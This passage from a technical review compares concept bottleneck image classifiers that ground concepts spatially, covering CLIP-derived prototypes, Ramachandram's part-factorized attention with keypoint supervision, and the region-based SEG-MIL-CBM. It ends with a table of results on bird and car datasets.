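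Each concept has one prototype, as in the network of Xu and colleagues. For each patch, CLIP's scores select seven concepts, and the network weights their prototypes by similarity to the patch's features. The weighted prototypes are averaged over all patches, and an auxiliary classifier is trained to identify the species from this average. This trains each prototype to resemble the patches that CLIP repeatedly associates with its concept.

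The prototypes then act as targets for the concept maps. The network keeps the three most similar of the seven concepts in each cell and suppresses the others. A softmax over the grid turns the similarities of concept $c$ into shares $T_c(i,j)$ that add up to 1. Another softmax does the same for $V_c(i,j)$, the influence of each cell on the concept's score. The location loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, which is 0 if the two sets of shares match:

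$$L_{local}=\sum_c\sum_{i,j}V_c(i,j)\,\log\frac{V_c(i,j)}{T_c(i,j)}$$

Suppose the prototype puts 90% of its weight on the first of two cells. The loss is 0 if the cells influence the concept score in the same proportion, 0.51 if they influence it equally, and 1.76 if the proportions are reversed. The paper calculates this influence with gradients. Because the network averages its features and then takes a weighted sum, the influence equals the ordinary concept map up to a constant factor. The loss therefore trains the map directly, with the prototype in place of a human outline.

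The full loss adds this term to the losses for the species and the auxiliary classifier. No term compares a concept's score with a label for its presence, and the softmax ignores any constant added to a whole map, so what a score means depends on the locations being right. On the bird photographs, 62.8% of the concepts that contributed most to the predictions were present according to the human labels, compared with 55.2% for the better of two earlier models.

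A toy experiment supports the use of prototypes. The researchers gave the network three candidate prototypes for each handwritten digit, the correct one and two random ones, and trained it only to classify groups of four digits. Most prototypes ended up matching their own digit. But the wrong candidates were random, whereas CLIP's errors may be consistent, as with SALF-CBM.

#### The size of the marked region

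To test location, the researchers computed a Grad-CAM map for each concept, marked all values above half of the map's maximum and checked whether the marked area contained the keypoint of the correct part. On the full bird dataset with human labels, the marked area contained the keypoint in 75.8% of cases, compared with 59.8% and 51.2% for two earlier models trained without human concept labels.

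Some of this improvement may come from marking larger areas, which contain more keypoints by chance. In a smaller test with 300 bird photographs, the researchers also drew boxes around the parts. The marked area covered 51.2% of a box, up from 37.6% with the better earlier model, but IoU overlap rose only from 28.3% to 29.7%. On these averages, the new areas must be about 1.7 times as large. The result for cars is more convincing because IoU rose from 18.2% to 30.4%.

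A more direct test is to black out the part of the bird that a concept refers to. When the researchers did this, the new model's concept probabilities kept 79% of their value on average, compared with 87% and 90% for the earlier models. The new model therefore depends more on the correct part, but on average most of the probability remains without it.

The bottleneck identified 75.2% of the bird species, against 78.3% for an ordinary ResNet-50, and 79.3% of the car models, against 83.5%.

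The assumption fails when different parts look the same on their own. A white patch could come from a throat or a belly, and they can be distinguished only by seeing the surrounding bird. Reducing the patches from 56 to 32 pixels lowered the IoU, which the researchers attribute to CLIP no longer recognising the part. In a landscape, "natural light" would apply to nearly every patch, but each patch can support only three concepts, so it would compete with everything else visible there. The researchers also acknowledge that the model inherits CLIP's biases.

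### Assigning concepts to known parts

*Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (Ramachandram, 2026) builds prior knowledge about birds into the network, such as the fact that wing colour belongs to the wing. A fixed table assigns 293 of the 312 bird concepts to one of 12 body parts, with 39 assigned to the wing. The other 19 concepts describe overall size or shape.

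The features come from DINOv3, a vision transformer whose weights stay fixed. A transformer divides the image into patches, here on a 32×32 grid, and updates each patch's features using those of all the others. For every part $p$, the new model learns a query $q_p$, which is a list of numbers that determines how much attention each patch $n$ receives:

$$s_p(n)=\frac{q_p\cdot k_n}{\sqrt d}+\log(g_n+\varepsilon)-\frac{\lVert\phi_n-\mu_p\rVert^2}{2\sigma_p^2}$$

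The first term compares the query with the patch's features $k_n$, where $d$ is their length. In the second term, $g_n$ is the estimated probability that the patch shows the bird, and the tiny constant $\varepsilon$ avoids taking the logarithm of 0. The third term lowers the score of patches at positions $\phi_n$ far from the part's expected position $\mu_p$. At the starting value, $\sigma_p=5$, it multiplies the weight of a patch five steps away by 0.61 and the weight of a patch 15 steps away by 0.01.

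A softmax over the patches turns these scores into an attention map $a_p(n)$, and the part's features are the average of the patch features weighted by this map. A wing concept can use only the wing's features. The model has one map per part, so all 39 wing concepts share the wing map.

#### A few dozen marked photographs

The table guarantees that a wing concept uses the features collected by the wing query. It does not guarantee that this query finds the wing. The expected position is an average over many photographs, and a bird may face left in one and right in the next. Ramachandram therefore adds an alignment loss for photographs with keypoints. It compares the average position of the attention with the keypoint $t_p$ of each visible part:

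$$L_{al}=\sum_{p\ \text{visible}}\ell\Big(\sum_n a_p(n)\,\phi_n-t_p\Big)$$

The function $\ell$ is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so one badly misplaced part does not dominate training. The loss constrains only the average position of the attention. Attention split equally between the two ends of a bird would average to a position in the middle, so another loss encourages each map to concentrate.

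The next table shows the effect of adding keypoints. A part counts as found if its attention peaks within one patch of the keypoint. Peaks placed randomly on the grid would meet this criterion less than 1% of the time.

| Photographs with keypoints | Parts found | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0% | 86.4% |
| 27 | 52.8% | 88.5% |
| 54 | 60.1% | 88.7% |
| 539 | 67.0% | 88.8% |
| 5,394 | 70.4% | 88.9% |

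The first 27 photographs produce most of the gain. That is enough for 200 species, probably because the model has to learn only 12 parts, which all birds share. Without keypoints, accuracy differs from the fully supervised model's by 2.5 points in the paper's table, although the abstract states that it stays within one point.

Ramachandram also tried to replace the keypoints with automatically discovered parts. The better version found only 21.4% of the parts, and some of the discovered parts were branches or fences.

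#### The right location with leaked information

Even when attention falls on the right patch, the evidence can come from elsewhere in the image. DINOv3 mixes information from the whole image into every patch before the routing table applies, so a wing patch may contain information about the head. Blurring the wing or the head would show how much this matters, but the published results measure only where the attention falls.

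The concept scores can also leak information about the species. Ramachandram compared joint training with a version that froze the concept block before training the classifier. The joint version found 70.8% of the parts and identified 89.0% of the species, while the frozen one found 64.2% and identified 77.1%. When he randomly corrupted half of the concepts, the frozen version lost nearly all of its accuracy, while the joint version lost hardly any. He concludes that joint training puts additional information about the species into the sizes of the scores. Joint training therefore made the maps more accurate but the scores less faithful to the concept names.

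The method needs photographs of a single object in a familiar pose, so it is poorly suited to landscapes, which have no fixed list of parts and no usual distance between, for example, a road and a mountain. But its handling of the 19 size and shape concepts would transfer well. These use a separate query that covers the whole bird and has no expected position. A landscape network could treat "natural light" the same way and report its score without presenting a small region as its location.

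### Scoring regions one by one

SEG-MIL-CBM divides the photograph into regions before it predicts any concepts. Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025) assume in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* that other models can find these regions. CLIP selects the concepts that best fit the photograph, Grounding DINO draws boxes around areas that match the concepts' names, and SAM, a general segmentation model, outlines what is in each box. The method discards very small and very large regions and merges those that overlap heavily.

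The network then receives each region as a separate image, with everything else masked out. From region $r$ it computes a list of concept scores $z_r$. The score of class $y$ is a weighted sum over the regions:

$$\text{score}_y=\sum_r\alpha_{r,y}\,(w_y\cdot z_r+b_y)$$

The weights $\alpha_{r,y}$ measure how much attention each region receives, and they add up to 1 for each class. For example, a bird region with a class score of 4 and a weight of 0.75 contributes 3, while a water region with a class score of −1 and a weight of 0.25 contributes −0.25. A second loss makes the list $z_r$ point in the same direction as CLIP's concept scores for that region.

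If each region is encoded separately, the concept scores for a bird region cannot depend on the water around it, even when the network has large receptive fields. The outline of the mask still reveals the bird's shape.

#### How much the regions help

On the bird photographs, the model located the bird's annotated parts in 56.0% of cases, compared with 4.4% for a random pixel. Ranking the same regions by CLIP's own scores gave 55.9%, so training added almost nothing. As Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge, the localization comes from the models that prepared the regions.

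They also used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto water or land backgrounds, in which most training images pair water birds with water. Worst-group accuracy, meaning accuracy on the combination of bird and background each model handled worst, was 72.0% for SEG-MIL-CBM with a ResNet-50 and 65.1% for their own version of SALF-CBM, which learns its maps from CLIP's scores for circled regions. In a separate comparison using a transformer, replacing the regions with the full image lowered worst-group accuracy from 71.3% to 68.7%, and weighting all regions equally lowered it to 66.5%. Dividing up the image thus helps only if the network learns which regions to ignore. Two methods that are designed for such correlations and don't use concepts reached 86.0% and 92.9%.

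The evidence for the concept names is weaker than the evidence for the regions. Removing the loss that ties the concept scores to CLIP had no clear effect on Waterbirds accuracy, so accuracy is not evidence that the scores measure the concepts they are named for. When compared with human labels for the birds, the most important concepts had a mean average precision of 18.4%, against 17.1% for the concept names attached to the regions with the most attention and 11.2% for random concepts.

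On ordinary tasks, with CLIP's transformer as the image network, the model reached 77.4% accuracy in identifying bird species and 51.2% in identifying scenes in Places365. A simple classifier on the same kind of features reached 81.0% and 55.1%.

If SAM merges a bird with the branch beneath it, the network cannot separate them later, and if the detector misses the bird, no region shows it. Concepts that fill the picture are also a problem. The program discards very large regions, so it might remove an "ocean" region, and "natural light" has no outline.

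### Comparing the sources of position

Instance-level labels and small patches provide no information about a concept's position. Compactness adds a general assumption about the concept's size, but not its position. The other methods use positions from people or another model, so their maps cannot be more reliable than those positions. The table compares five of the methods.

| Method | Source of position | Network | Location result |
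|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking masks (Wan and colleagues) | Assumption that concepts are compact | Convolutional | Alignment error on birds from 6.892 to 0.959 |
| Coherence loss (Patrício and colleagues) | Lesion masks from a segmentation network | Convolutional | No test against labelled concept positions |
| *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* | CLIP's scores for patches | Convolutional, guided by CLIP's transformer | Keypoint in the marked area for 75.8% of bird concepts, against 59.8% for the better earlier model |
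| Part-factorized model (Ramachandram) | Table of body parts and human keypoints | Transformer | 8.0% of bird parts found without keypoints, 52.8% with 27 photographs, 70.4% with all |
| SEG-MIL-CBM (Eisenberg and colleagues) | Regions from CLIP, Grounding DINO and SAM | Convolutional and transformer versions | 56.0% on birds, against 55.9% for CLIP's ranking of the same regions |

Four of the five studies used the same bird photographs, but no two measured location in the same way. Marking an area that contains the keypoint is much easier than placing a peak within one patch of it, so the 75.8% and 70.4% scores are not a fair comparison of how well the models locate parts. Ramachandram's best result comes from a fixed transformer with a 32×32 grid, so it does not show whether 27 photographs would help a convolutional network with a coarser 7×7 grid as much.

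Species accuracy is slightly easier to compare. Wan and colleagues and the *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* both exceed the same earlier label-free baseline, by 1.8 and 2.0 percentage points respectively, although one uses a ResNet-18 and the other a ResNet-50. The only direct comparison between two models with concept maps is on Waterbirds, where Eisenberg and colleagues rebuilt SALF-CBM because its full training code was not public. That comparison measured how well the models classified birds on unusual backgrounds, not where their maps placed the concepts.
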